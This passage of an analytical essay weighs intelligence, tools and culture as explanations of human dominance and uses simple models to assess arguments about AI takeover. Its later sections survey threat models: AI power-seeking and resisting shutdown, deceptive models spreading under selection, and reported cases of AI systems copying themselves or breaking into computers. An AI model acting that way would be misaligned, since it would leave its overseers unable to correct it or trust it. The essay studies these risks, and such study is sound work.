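Tools therefore deserve either nearly all the credit or about a third of it, though the starting point and the result are the same. The reason becomes clear if we split the gain into three parts:

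2,999 = 2 + 999 + 1,998

Ability alone would have added 2, and tools alone would have added 999. The remaining 1,998 appears only when both have risen, so whichever rises last seems to have produced it. In human evolution, ability and tools probably rose by turns, so the division of credit could fall anywhere between the two rows of the table.

Removing one factor at a time doesn't divide the credit either. If power is 3,000, returning tools to 1 lowers it by 2,997, and returning ability to 1 instead lowers it by 2,000. The two losses add up to 4,997, much more than the total gain of 2,999.

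We can get a single answer by choosing a rule. Averaging the two orders gives tools about 67% of the credit, while using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, gives them about 86%. Both rules are consistent, but the percentages they produce are not findings about human history.

The model is a simplification, because some tools work equally well whoever uses them. Vinding imagines everyone waking up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Their cars would go no faster, and they would have no more energy available. They might build better machines later, but most machines already reach 15 to 40% of the efficiency that physics allows, and even a machine at 15% could double its efficiency fewer than three times. A car's top speed depends on the car and hardly at all on the driver's intelligence, so credit is easier to assign in such cases.

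### A threshold for using tools

Gloor's threshold makes the order of the changes matter even more, because the share of credit for tools can now range from nothing to almost everything. Suppose tools are useless to anyone whose ability is below 2. If tools rise to 1,000 while ability is still 1, power stays at 1. When ability later rises to 3, power jumps to 3,000, so the entire gain is credited to ability. If ability rises first, tools are still credited with 2,997 of the 2,999 points gained.

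A threshold can also turn a small difference in ability into an enormous difference in power. With tools at 1,000, an ability of 1.9 gives a power of 1.9, while an ability of 2.1 gives a power of 2,100. An increase of about 10% in ability multiplies power by more than a thousand. A huge gap in power between two species is therefore weak evidence of a huge gap in intelligence.

The threshold depends on the tools as well as the user, so it would be lower for Baumann's lion-tailored tools. If someone redesigned all the tools to suit an ability of 1, a chimpanzee's power in this model would rise from 1 to 1,000 without any change in its brain. The real threshold is less clear-cut, since captive apes can already use some human tools.

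Vinding doubts that a threshold on a single scale makes sense. A gifted mathematician with poor social skills and a charming person who is bad at mathematics would benefit from different tools. The ability that matters most for culture may be learning from others rather than reasoning, since that is where young children and apes differed most.

### Three comparisons

Specifying who is being compared with whom removes much of the disagreement. The table shows power in the model when the threshold is 2.

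| | Tools = 1 | Tools = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee (ability 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Human (ability 3) | 3 | 3,000 |

Vinding's example of a lone human and a lone chimpanzee belongs in the left-hand column. Without tools or a culture to learn from, the human has only a small advantage, and in a real forest the chimpanzee might well do better. Gloor's reply belongs in the right-hand column. He admits that humans are cheating to some extent, because chimpanzee children get no free education. But he argues that even if society did all it could to produce highly capable chimpanzees, they would not get very far.

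Both claims can be true. Taking tools away from humans nearly closes the gap between them and chimpanzees, but giving chimpanzees the same tools does not. Only humans have the ability to use the tools in a modern city, and those tools are why that ability makes such a large difference.

The answer changes when we compare people today with people 100,000 years ago, since both groups belong in the bottom row. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that early humans presumably had a similar potential to learn modern language, mathematics and science, but had nobody to teach them. If so, ability stayed at about 3 while tools rose from 1 to 1,000, and tools and accumulated knowledge deserve nearly all the credit. Vinding therefore places the great leap in human power between early humans and today's, rather than between chimpanzees and early humans, and argues that AI could not repeat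 it. Gloor notes that better nutrition has raised IQ scores and that genetic evolution may have done so too. These gains would increase ability's share of the credit, but they are small compared with the growth of technology.

Whether intelligence or tools explain the difference in power between two people alive today depends on where they live. Suppose that in two villages, a person's power is their ability multiplied by the value of their tools. In the first, everyone's tools are worth 100 and abilities range from 2 to 3, so power ranges from 200 to 300 and ability explains all of the variation. In the second, everyone has an ability of 3 but tools range from 10 to 100, so power ranges from 30 to 300 and tools explain all of it. Vinding's claim that world GDP is a far better guide than IQ to what a randomly chosen person can achieve fits the second village, while Gloor's use of von Neumann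 fits the first.

Researchers often study such differences with the analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides the variation in a population among its causes. Lewontin calls the result local, because it depends on which people and environments the population contains. *Diversity and its causes* asks which mixture of people and environments should be the standard. It could be an even mixture of all the possibilities, one that suits the researcher's interests, or the one that history produced.

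The method can also mislead about what would happen if conditions changed. Suppose half of a population has an ability of 1 and half has an ability of 3. Within each half, tools are worth 90 for half the people and 100 for the rest. The standard deviation of power, a measure of how widely it varies, is about 96. If everyone gets the better tools, it rises to 100, even though tools no longer differ. Lewontin made the same point about genes and environments, where removing one source of variation can increase the total.

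The analysis is still useful for decisions about a particular population. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* defends it with a medical example. A doctor can know that cholesterol helps to block arteries without knowing how much it adds to the risk of heart disease, or how much exercise reduces that risk. Similarly, an employer might reasonably ask whether to hire abler staff or buy better software. The answer would be useful to that employer but wouldn't help explain why humans dominate lions.

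### Where intelligence pays most

In the multiplication model, tools amplify differences in intelligence, as Gloor claims, but only in absolute terms. When the value of tools rises from 1 to 1,000, the difference in power between people with abilities of 3 and 2 also grows from 1 to 1,000, but the abler person remains 1.5 times as powerful. This ratio grows if the best tools are too difficult for the less able person to use, and shrinks if the tool replaces the user's own thinking, as a pocket calculator does for people who are slow at arithmetic.

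The effect of better tools therefore depends on the environment. Gloor offers a tentative list of features that make intelligence pay:

- Lawfulness, so that there are regular patterns to learn.
- The right level of difficulty, since a problem that everyone can solve gives nobody an advantage.
- Variety, with many different things to explore.
- Features that earlier design or selection has already shaped in useful ways, as engineers have shaped roads.
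- Insights that transfer from one problem to another, helped by a common medium such as a human language or a programming language.
- Plenty of data.
- Many discoveries still to make, rather than known tricks to perfect.

A modern city has more of most of these than the savannah does, which is why Einstein could be formidable in a city but helpless on the savannah.

As technology advances, the last item can reduce the advantage of greater intelligence. Gloor gives the example of poker. He thought the best player's advantage over an average one had probably shrunk over the previous five years, partly because teaching sites had become popular, players had more advanced software to learn from, and the game was closer to being solved. But he argues that poker is a narrow game in which people have already found the easy improvements, unlike gaining influence in the world.

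Vinding makes a similar argument from chess. Elo ratings predict how often one player will beat another. A novice has a rating of about 800, the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and perfect play would score about 3,600 by one estimate. The gap between a novice and Carlsen is thus almost three times the gap between Carlsen and perfect play. Vinding thinks that many other complex tasks may be similar, especially those that humans evolved to do well, such as dealing with other people. If he is right, we can learn little from von Neumann's lead over ordinary people about how much further a machine could go.

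But games between nearly perfect chess players usually end in a draw, so beyond some point, even a much deeper understanding of chess doesn't help a player win more games. Invention has no known equivalent of a perfect game. Chess and poker are therefore better guides to tasks with fixed rules than to technology, where people can keep finding new tasks.

### Advanced technology and a quick AI takeover

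Gloor expects a quick AI takeover to become more likely as technology advances, unless people have protected their tools from the AI. He mentions a film in which a computer controls the street lights, which could only happen if the lights were already computerised.

Vinding gives three reasons to doubt Gloor's prediction. In a more advanced society, the newcomer's opponents would also be more capable, and closer to the limits of what anyone can do. The newcomer would have more technology to master before it could take over. And people may have learned more about the risks of AI, so they would know better what to expect and how to counter it.

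The multiplication model can show where the two disagree. Let the defenders have ability a and tools T. Let the newcomer have ability b and be able to use a share s of the same tools. The newcomer's power relative to the defenders' is

(b × sT) / (a × T) = s × b / a

T cancels, so technological progress by itself favours neither side. A machine with three times the defenders' ability becomes more powerful than they are only if it can use more than a third of their tools. Gloor expects progress to increase s, since software can operate more and more of what people own. Vinding's point about having more to master is a reason to expect s to fall, and so is his point about preparation, since prepared defenders would protect their tools better. His point about more capable opponents concerns b/a, because defenders can also use good software to help them think.

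Gloor is probably right about the long-run direction of s, since software could operate almost nothing in 1950 and can now operate banks, factories and power grids. Having more to learn is also less of an obstacle for a machine than for a person if the knowledge is written down. Protection is harder to predict because it depends on what people decide to do. The model also leaves out technologies that make attack easier than defence. A newcomer could use these to do great harm even while weaker than everyone else.

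Baumann thinks there is a decent probability that a machine more intelligent than people would achieve dominance, partly because it might coerce people into doing what it could not do itself. But he doubts that a single number like b can describe a machine's ability, and he expects machines to overtake people in one domain after another rather than in all at once. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, likewise expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. A machine might then be far better than people at writing software but worse at winning allies, and its chance of taking over would depend on which abilities that required.

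The speed of improvement matters too, because a small lead widens only when growth is faster than exponential. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made this point about competing AIs to 80,000 Hours. The capable opponents Vinding describes would therefore defend well against a newcomer that improves at the same rate as they do, but much less well against one whose lead makes it improve faster.

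## The argument from human dominance to AI dominance

Many people who worry about AI start from a simpler argument than Gloor's. Humans became more intelligent than other animals and gained control over them, so a machine more intelligent than humans could gain control over humans. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, called this the "second species" argument. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can.) It has three premises:

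1. Humans dominate other animals because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. Anything that surpasses humans in those abilities will dominate humans.
3. AI will surpass humans in those abilities.

If all three premises are true, AI will dominate humans. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* adds that the future would then lose most of its value. That conclusion needs a further premise about what AI would want, since a dominant AI might care about people.

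The second premise also doesn't follow from the first, because humans could plan against an AI in a way that lions can't plan against humans. An ability that decides a contest when only one side has it may matter less when both sides have a lot of it.

### Five versions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humans to gorillas, whose fate depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. In a 2015 talk quoted by AI Impacts, Bostrom asked why chimpanzees or Neanderthals had never switched humanity off, though they had reasons to. He answered that humans can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would be much better at this. The Neanderthals are a weak example, because nobody has shown that modern humans out-planned them. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell framed the "gorilla problem"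 as the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

Ngo's version attributes human control of the world to coordinating complex societies and using advanced technology, not to individual intelligence alone. Ngo expects AI to become better than humans at the tasks that make these possible. If AI systems then don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo later divided the argument into four claims: AI will be much more intelligent than humans, it will pursue large, long-term goals, those goals will by default conflict with human ones, and it will therefore gain control. Ngo was most confident of the first claim, then the last, and less confident of the two about goals.

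Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, called intelligent agency "an extremely powerful force" and set out a careful argument with six premises. *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024) gives a much shorter version, in which AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and concludes "That's scary". Carlsmith admits that this is "very far from airtight logic". It also assumes what the other versions try to prove, since its premise is that AI would be more powerful as well as more intelligent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise think the debate should be about power. The short version gives good reason to be careful about building such a species, but it doesn't support the claim that greater intelligence would produce one.

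Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this argument most confidently. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), which describes their book, they consider intelligence the special power that made humans dominant, and expect a greater intelligence to take humanity's place. It could do so without hating people, just as humans destroy orangutans' forests for the land even though most people wish orangutans well.

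Yudkowsky and Soares also tell a story in which an AI only about as capable as a "moderately genius human" defeats humanity. The AI can copy itself almost instantly, think faster than people and work without breaks. These advantages are different from greater intelligence. Adding a thousand copies of a good engineer enlarges the workforce, so the effect is closer to population growth in Kremer's model than to adding a single brilliant mind.

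Proponents of the argument compare a conflict with superintelligent AI to a game against Stockfish, a chess program. People can predict that Stockfish will beat any human, even though they can't predict its moves. But chess players begin with equal pieces, whereas people currently own nearly all the land, factories and weapons. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that the argument assumes a lead in intelligence will eventually outweigh any lead in other resources, and knows of no good reason to believe this.

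### Culture and the first premise

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks the first premise is wrong about why humans dominate. In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, Levy (2016) calls its explanation the "Martian" model, after the film in which a stranded astronaut survives by working everything out for himself. He argues that people dominate because they have cumulative culture, and that their individual problem-solving isn't very far ahead of a gorilla's.

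Besides the Franklin expedition, Levy cites the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia. In 1861 its members copied an Aboriginal way of preparing the seeds of the nardoo plant, but left out the roasting. The food filled their stomachs while depriving them of vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths.

Levy concludes that an AI with great intelligence but no culture might have little power over people. But he concedes that it could win without culture, just as humans outcompete birds without flying. He also sees no reason in principle why AI systems couldn't have their own culture. They would then have the source of human success as well as greater intelligence, and might find better ways to choose which innovations to keep.

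The second concession matters more now than it did in 2016, because language models now learn from enormous amounts of human-written text and so begin with much of the culture that Levy thought an AI might lack. Ngo also expected culture to matter. *AGI safety from first principles* argues that AI systems will copy themselves, learn from one another and improve one another as they progress from human-level ability to superintelligence.

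Levy nonetheless hopes that AI would have a reason to keep people around. Groups reason better when their members disagree. People tend to look for evidence that supports their own ideas. This is a fault in a lone thinker but useful in a group, because rivals look for evidence on the other side. An AI society might therefore value human opinions for their variety, and people might keep up by adopting its inventions.

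Levy admits that AI systems might be able to simulate this variety instead. Even if they couldn't, being useful to a more powerful species doesn't give anyone control. Farmers value chickens and keep many of them, but the chickens don't decide how they live. Keeping up is a better hope, but it depends on how quickly people can copy AI's inventions compared with how quickly AI makes new ones.

Grace uses the same view of human history to question how much a single clever machine could do. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of Bob's advantage comes from discoveries made since Alice's time and from his ability to coordinate with millions of other people.

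The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann working on it. Grace therefore argues that people who expect one AI somewhat cleverer than a human to invent better weapons than a whole society are wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand. An AI twice as clever as anyone else would get a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, rather than technology twice as good, and it would get that share only if people let it own things. If its earnings went to its owners, its work would make them more powerful.

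A hundred thousand copies of an AI system would make up for Grace's factor if they had enough computers and could work together. Grace guesses that AI will be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating, and so at least as able to compete as the simple intelligence argument implies. But her argument changes when people should expect trouble, because the relevant comparison is between AI systems together and human society together. A machine could surpass every individual person long before AI surpassed society.

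### Vinding's steps from zero to one

Vinding argues against the second premise. On his account, two steps separate modern humans from chimpanzees: symbolic language and technology that each generation improves. Humans went from having neither to having both, and no later species can repeat that. People who first learn to predict the motions of the planets gain far more than astronomers who later make the predictions slightly more accurate. Similarly, an AI could increase the hundreds of quintillions of joules of energy that humanity already harvests each year, but it couldn't be the first to use energy from outside the body.

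Vinding therefore rejects the idea that AI would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to chimpanzees. Physics, economics and game theory apply to any mind, however advanced. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish don't understand humans mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought.

Understanding an opponent in general terms isn't enough to defeat it, though. A chess player can know how Stockfish works and still lose every game. One side can also replace another without having an ability the other lacks entirely. Neanderthals and modern humans both made good tools, and any advantage modern humans had was probably one of degree.

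AI may also have taken a new step of this kind. People have to teach every child from the beginning, but a computer can copy everything a trained model has learned in the time it takes to copy a file. Chimpanzees could hardly have predicted language, and people may be no better at predicting the steps that remain.

Vinding's evidence from chess shows how wide the range of human ability can be. Computers first beat human novices in the 1950s, but took more than four decades to progress from there to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. By then they had about a million times more computing power. This progress was much slower than some writers imagine for AI, using a scale with chimpanzees at 60, the "village idiot" at 90 and Einstein at 100, on which AI passes from ordinary people to Einstein almost immediately. If other abilities are similar to chess, people would have plenty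 of warning between the first AI as capable as an average person and the first to surpass everyone.

Vinding's chess ratings also put Carlsen much closer to perfect play than to a novice. But the smaller gap can still decide nearly every game. If a player's rating is d points below an opponent's, the share of the points the player can expect to win is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a draw counts as half a point. Against a perfect player, d is 718 for Carlsen, who could expect about 1.6 points from 100 games. An early beginner, with a rating of about 300, could expect about one point from 2.9 million games against Carlsen. The two gaps differ enormously, but the stronger player wins the match in both cases. The chess evidence is therefore a better argument against a sudden AI takeover than against an eventual one.

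In a comment in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo gives another reason to doubt that AI will repeat the leap from chimpanzees to humans. Ngo suggests that chimpanzees have considerable general intelligence, but that evolution didn't direct it towards learning the skills needed for economically valuable work. In humans, a few small adaptations redirected this intelligence towards those skills, and human power grew enormously. AI developers have been directing their systems towards valuable work from the start, so there may be less unused ability for a small change to release.

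### LeCun and the people who rule

In 2023, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI and then Meta's chief AI scientist, posted another objection to the second premise on social media. He called it a fallacy to equate intelligence with dominance, because the most intelligent people don't rule the others. Politicians and business leaders often have staff who are more intelligent than they are, and most of these staff don't want to replace their boss. LeCun thinks engineers will design AI to be like such staff.

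Some evidence supports the part about ability. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than people of average IQ. Elected politicians seem to be only somewhat more intelligent than average. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major political force.

One objection is that people are too similar for such comparisons to show much. Grace replies that they are not so similar, and gives chess as an example. A better objection is that clever employees are few, need other people's help and live under the same laws as their boss. If an employee tries to take over, the boss can call on police, courts and loyal staff. An AI that could make thousands of copies of itself and run the systems its owners rely on would be less constrained, even if it were no more intelligent than the employee.

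LeCun also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. He says chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have that desire because they evolved in hierarchical social groups, whereas orangutans are clever but lack it. Yudkowsky and Soares use orangutans to make nearly the opposite point, that people have no special drive to dominate them but have still made them dependent on human decisions by clearing forests for farmland.

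Another reply to LeCun is that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI asked to cure a disease could do more with extra money and computers, and couldn't finish if someone switched it off. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. Grace objects that a goal has to make taking power worth the trouble. Controlling the universe would help a person find romance, but no sensible person looks for romance that way. Taking power might be much easier for a very capable AI, so how many goals would justify a takeover is an empirical question. LeCun's obedient staff member is something engineers aim to build, and LeCun's objection succeeds only if they can build it.

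### What AI would have to surpass

The third premise is hard to judge until someone specifies which abilities it covers. A calculator is better than everyone at arithmetic, as AI Impacts notes, but doesn't dominate anyone. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects AI to surpass people at essentially everything, partly because computer chips operate at least a million times faster than neurons. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would have the equivalent of 11 days to consider each second of a negotiation.

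Thinking faster helps less when most of the time goes to something else, such as waiting for the results of medical trials. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. A careful child can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and chaotic weather may limit AI forecasts almost as much as human ones. Grace guesses that the tasks that matter leave a lot of room above human performance, but considers the question open. Competition between people usually leaves some room, because one side needs only to be better than the other. But if both sides in a lawsuit have brilliant AI lawyers, neither gains much. The third premise is therefore more plausible for control over people than for control over nature, and depends on who has access to the AI.

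### Whether AI systems are replicators

The comparison with species also has the unstated premise that AI systems would compete as animals do. Natural selection gave animals a tendency to preserve themselves and to take food and territory from others. A machine that was not shaped in this way, such as a pocket calculator, need not have these tendencies.

AI systems are replicators in the sense that people copy trained models, which are files of numbers, and tend to make more copies of the ones users like. But people also grow more of the wheat varieties they prefer, and wheat has no control over farmers. For the comparison with a rival species to work, AI systems would also have to behave in ways that spread their own copies at people's expense.

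Hendrycks argues that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems. He calls an AI "selfish" if it tends to spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. By this definition, an AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish. Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection don't require genes, and AI development could meet all of them. AI systems differ from one another, new ones resemble those that developers copied or learned from, and some spread more than others.

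Suppose one company tells its AI not to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will usually make more money, and other companies will copy it. An AI deeply involved in a firm's daily work is also harder to switch off, so it is more likely to survive. Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI less safe. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, whereas language models develop abilities their makers did not expect. This shows that developers will trade some understanding for performance, but it doesn't show that they will end up with selfish machines.

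### Dogs and wolves

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, but it has produced many gentle and obedient animals, because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from having puppies. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decide which AI models to train, release and withdraw, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild, so Boudry and Friederich regard AI as domesticated.

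They also point out that, unlike in ordinary evolution, AI engineers make large, planned changes instead of relying on small random ones, and companies borrow ideas from competitors, which blurs the lines of descent. Being domesticated doesn't make an AI safe, since breeders have produced fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for killing, though the danger would then come from what the breeders wanted.

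Competition between breeders could still produce something none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich answer with the example of aviation, which became much safer in a competitive market because passengers, regulators and courts punished unsafe airlines. They acknowledge that AI has more ways to go wrong than an aeroplane and its makers understand it less well. Early plant breeders had a similar problem, since they knew nothing of genes and sometimes made crops poisonous by accident. A plane crash is also hard to hide, whereas a company might sell a deceptive AI for years before anyone noticed.

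Boudry and Friederich agree that an AI that already had selfish goals might hide them from its developers. But they argue that this takes selfishness for granted, and that for natural selection to produce it, models would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers stopping the trend. A simple model shows when that could happen. Suppose that deceptive AI models seem more useful and leave 10% more successors than honest ones, but developers catch and remove a share d of them in each generation. The ratio of deceptive to honest models then changes each generation by a factor of

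1.1 × (1 − d)

Deception spreads if developers catch fewer than about 9% of deceptive models and declines if they catch more. If they catch 20%, the ratio of deceptive to other models is multiplied by 0.88 each generation. If they catch 5%, it is multiplied by 1.045, and deceptive models go from 1% to 99% of the total in about 209 generations. That would take about two centuries if each generation took a year, but only about seven months if AI systems produced their own successors every day. Domestication therefore depends on how well developers can detect the traits they don't want, and detection becomes harder if models get better at hiding them.

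Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. They would expect natural selection to produce the dangerous behaviour he fears if AI systems began to copy themselves without human control and compete for computers and money. They call this "going feral", as when domestic animals escape and choose their own mates. Even then, they think very intelligent machines might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

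### The dispute over evolvable AI

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry renewed the debate in 2026 with a paper on "evolvable AI". Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* explains that they distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection happens without human control. Boudry replied that AI is still firmly in the breeder scenario. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeding can go wrong too, because people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails once in a million uses, testers would need about three million trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

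Müller and colleagues also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers to copy themselves. They admit that these abilities did not evolve, but think that such abilities could allow evolution to begin. But natural selection can't have much effect until the copies have heritable differences, somewhere to run and a way to avoid deletion. The experiments are therefore evidence that AI could go feral, but they don't show that it has.

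In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that people confuse two kinds of goal. Animals have lasting drives tied to their own survival, while AI systems have narrow targets that people set. A gene for deception spreads if the deception succeeds, but Boudry says a language model gains nothing by deceiving a user, since whether it gets copied doesn't depend on deception. This goes too far, because if flattering or misleading answers attract more users, developers have a reason to keep the model and train its successors the same way, even if the model has no interest in being copied. Boudry still supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can copy themselves.

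Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think the distinction between breeding and ecosystems is useful but too vague for regulators. They propose assessing how capable the whole system, including the software around the AI model, is of evolving. A model that can't copy itself on its own might do so with the help of other programs, so testing only the model could miss the danger.

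*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also examines a mixed case, in which AI programs design their own descendants but people decide which programs get computing power. The usual equations of evolution need changing because variation comes from design as well as chance. A small example shows how much control people might lose. Suppose people let each obedient program make two descendants and each disobedient program only one. A tenth of the obedient programs' descendants are disobedient, as are all of the disobedient programs' descendants. If there are 80 obedient and 20 disobedient programs, the next generation has 144 obedient and 36 disobedient ones. The disobedient share stays at 20%, although people favour obedience two to one. If half of the obedient programs' descendants were disobedient, the obedient share would eventually fall almost to zero.

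*Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) asks any AI that reads it not to make itself evolve. It argues that evolving replicators become a species of their own, that species compete for resources, and that competition for chips and energy has arguably begun. So far, however, people buy the chips and pay for the electricity, so the competition is mainly between people who want computing power and people who want the same resources for something else.

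AI could also gain control without being a dangerous kind of replicator. *Instrumental succession* (2026) stresses that evolution gave organisms the goal of reproducing, whereas engineers made AI, and warns against assuming that AI will act like an animal. It focuses on a gradual transfer of agency, in which people could hand over one decision after another because AI makes better ones, until nobody could easily take the decisions back. So the second species argument doesn't need evolution, but without it there must be some other reason for AI to take control or for people to give it away.

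### Predictions for AI

The competing explanations of human dominance lead to different expectations about a contest between people and AI.

| Explanation of human dominance | Which side wins | What gives the advantage | What people would see first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual intelligence | AI, once it is clearly more intelligent | Better reasoning and planning | AI outwits people in struggles for control, even with few resources |
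| Toolmaking | Whoever controls the machines, which for now means people | Factories, laboratories, robots, energy and access to them | AI runs and repairs physical equipment without human help |
| Cumulative culture | The side that shares and improves knowledge faster | Numbers, cooperation, accurate copying and a place in society | AI systems teach one another useful techniques that people don't know |
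| Feedback | The side whose progress speeds up most, if others can't copy it | A head start and strong returns from earlier improvements | Each generation of AI arrives sooner than the last, and the leader pulls away |

AI already proves famous theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but companies own these systems, and people choose what the systems work on and supply their computers. So an AI can surpass the best human minds at one difficult kind of reasoning without gaining control over anyone. This is evidence against the simplest intelligence explanation, in which better reasoning leads to dominance whatever tools each side has. The toolmaking explanation fits more easily, because people still control the machines.

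But success in mathematics is a poor test of whether a more broadly capable AI would remain under human control. Proving a theorem doesn't require allies, money or secrecy, and an AI that hasn't tried to take power provides little evidence about whether it could. Someone who attributes human dominance to intelligence can therefore reply that AI is not yet intelligent enough to take over. To make that reply testable, they would have to name the missing abilities in advance. Otherwise, they could give the same reply for as long as people stay in charge.

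## People with AI tools against AI acting alone

If humans dominate other animals because of their tools, people who have the best tools should also stay ahead of AI. AI complicates this prediction because it is one of those tools. For example, a bank can use an AI model to find flaws in its software before a hostile AI does. The contest is therefore between people who use AI and an AI that acts alone. Its outcome depends on how much people add to the AI they use, and on how well AI can manage without the machines and labour that people supply.

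### Power and control

The best-known case for people with AI tools is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously without becoming rivals to it. Like Baumann, they separate intelligence from power, and they argue that AI's power is what matters. Like Vinding, they attribute the gap between people today and their distant ancestors to technology rather than biology. They write that people today are already "superintelligent" by the standards of people without technology.

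Kapoor and Narayanan go further and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI, since people can add an AI's abilities to their own. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing. To keep people in control, they would limit what AI systems can do with those abilities, for example by auditing and monitoring the systems and giving each one access only to what its task requires.

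The earlier model, in which power is ability times tools, can express this argument. Suppose an AI acting alone has ability b and can use a share s of the tools T that people own. People who use an equally good AI also have ability b, minus a share ℓ that they lose by being slow or by overruling good advice. (If people improve on the AI, ℓ is negative.) The power of the AI acting alone, relative to theirs, is

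(b × sT) / ((1 − ℓ)b × T) = s / (1 − ℓ)

Better AI by itself favours neither side, because b cancels. If people lose 10% of their power by staying involved, an AI acting alone becomes more powerful than they are only when it can use more than 90% of their tools.

The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts much faster progress. It borrows a joke from a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which used the usual objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine could be larger than a human. A jumbo jet is clearly larger than a human, even though size has no single scale (a snake can be 40 feet long but only six inches wide) and a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than either alone. In the same way, Mozart was clearly more intelligent than a tree shrew, even though nobody can settle whether he was more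 intelligent than Einstein.

This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence is too vague to compare. It also suggests that counting "people with AI" as a competitor could be misleading, because the person on the train adds to its height, but not enough to matter. But the analogy leaves out control. A train driver adds nothing to the engine's pull and still decides when the train leaves. Similarly, people could contribute nothing to an AI's work and keep their power over it, as long as they hold the controls and the AI obeys them.

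Both conditions are in doubt. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a person who has to approve every decision either ends up approving them without real scrutiny or loses to a less careful competitor. They prefer oversight that intervenes only when needed. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* objects that their view seems to allow a human chief executive to leave most big decisions to AI, which would be control in name only.

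The AI Futures Project doubts that the AI would obey. It compares the problem to espionage, where an agency needs good computer security but also has to make sure that its own employees aren't enemy spies. The formula above assumes that the people's AI works for them. If it secretly favoured the other side, using it could leave them worse off than having no AI at all.

### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people and machines working together. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier, but this match ended in a 3–3 draw. Kasparov thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

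In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. Their opponents included grandmasters with their own computers. Kasparov attributed the win to the amateurs' skill at getting their programs to analyze the right positions in depth.

As chess programs improved, people had fewer of the programs' mistakes to correct. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a person teamed with a chess program can now hardly do better than defer to it. So people still improved their teams' play for some years after programs overtook them, but later contributed almost nothing.

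Kapoor and Narayanan regard chess as an exception because it rewards very fast calculation, which most work doesn't need. Where people need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, treats the history of chess as a parallel for AI in general. Experiments on other tasks can show which view is more accurate.

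### Knowing when to overrule the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, using almost entirely new studies. The results are in standard deviations, so a value of 0.5 means the team's average was half a standard deviation higher.

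| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly older, non-generative systems | Generative AI |
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

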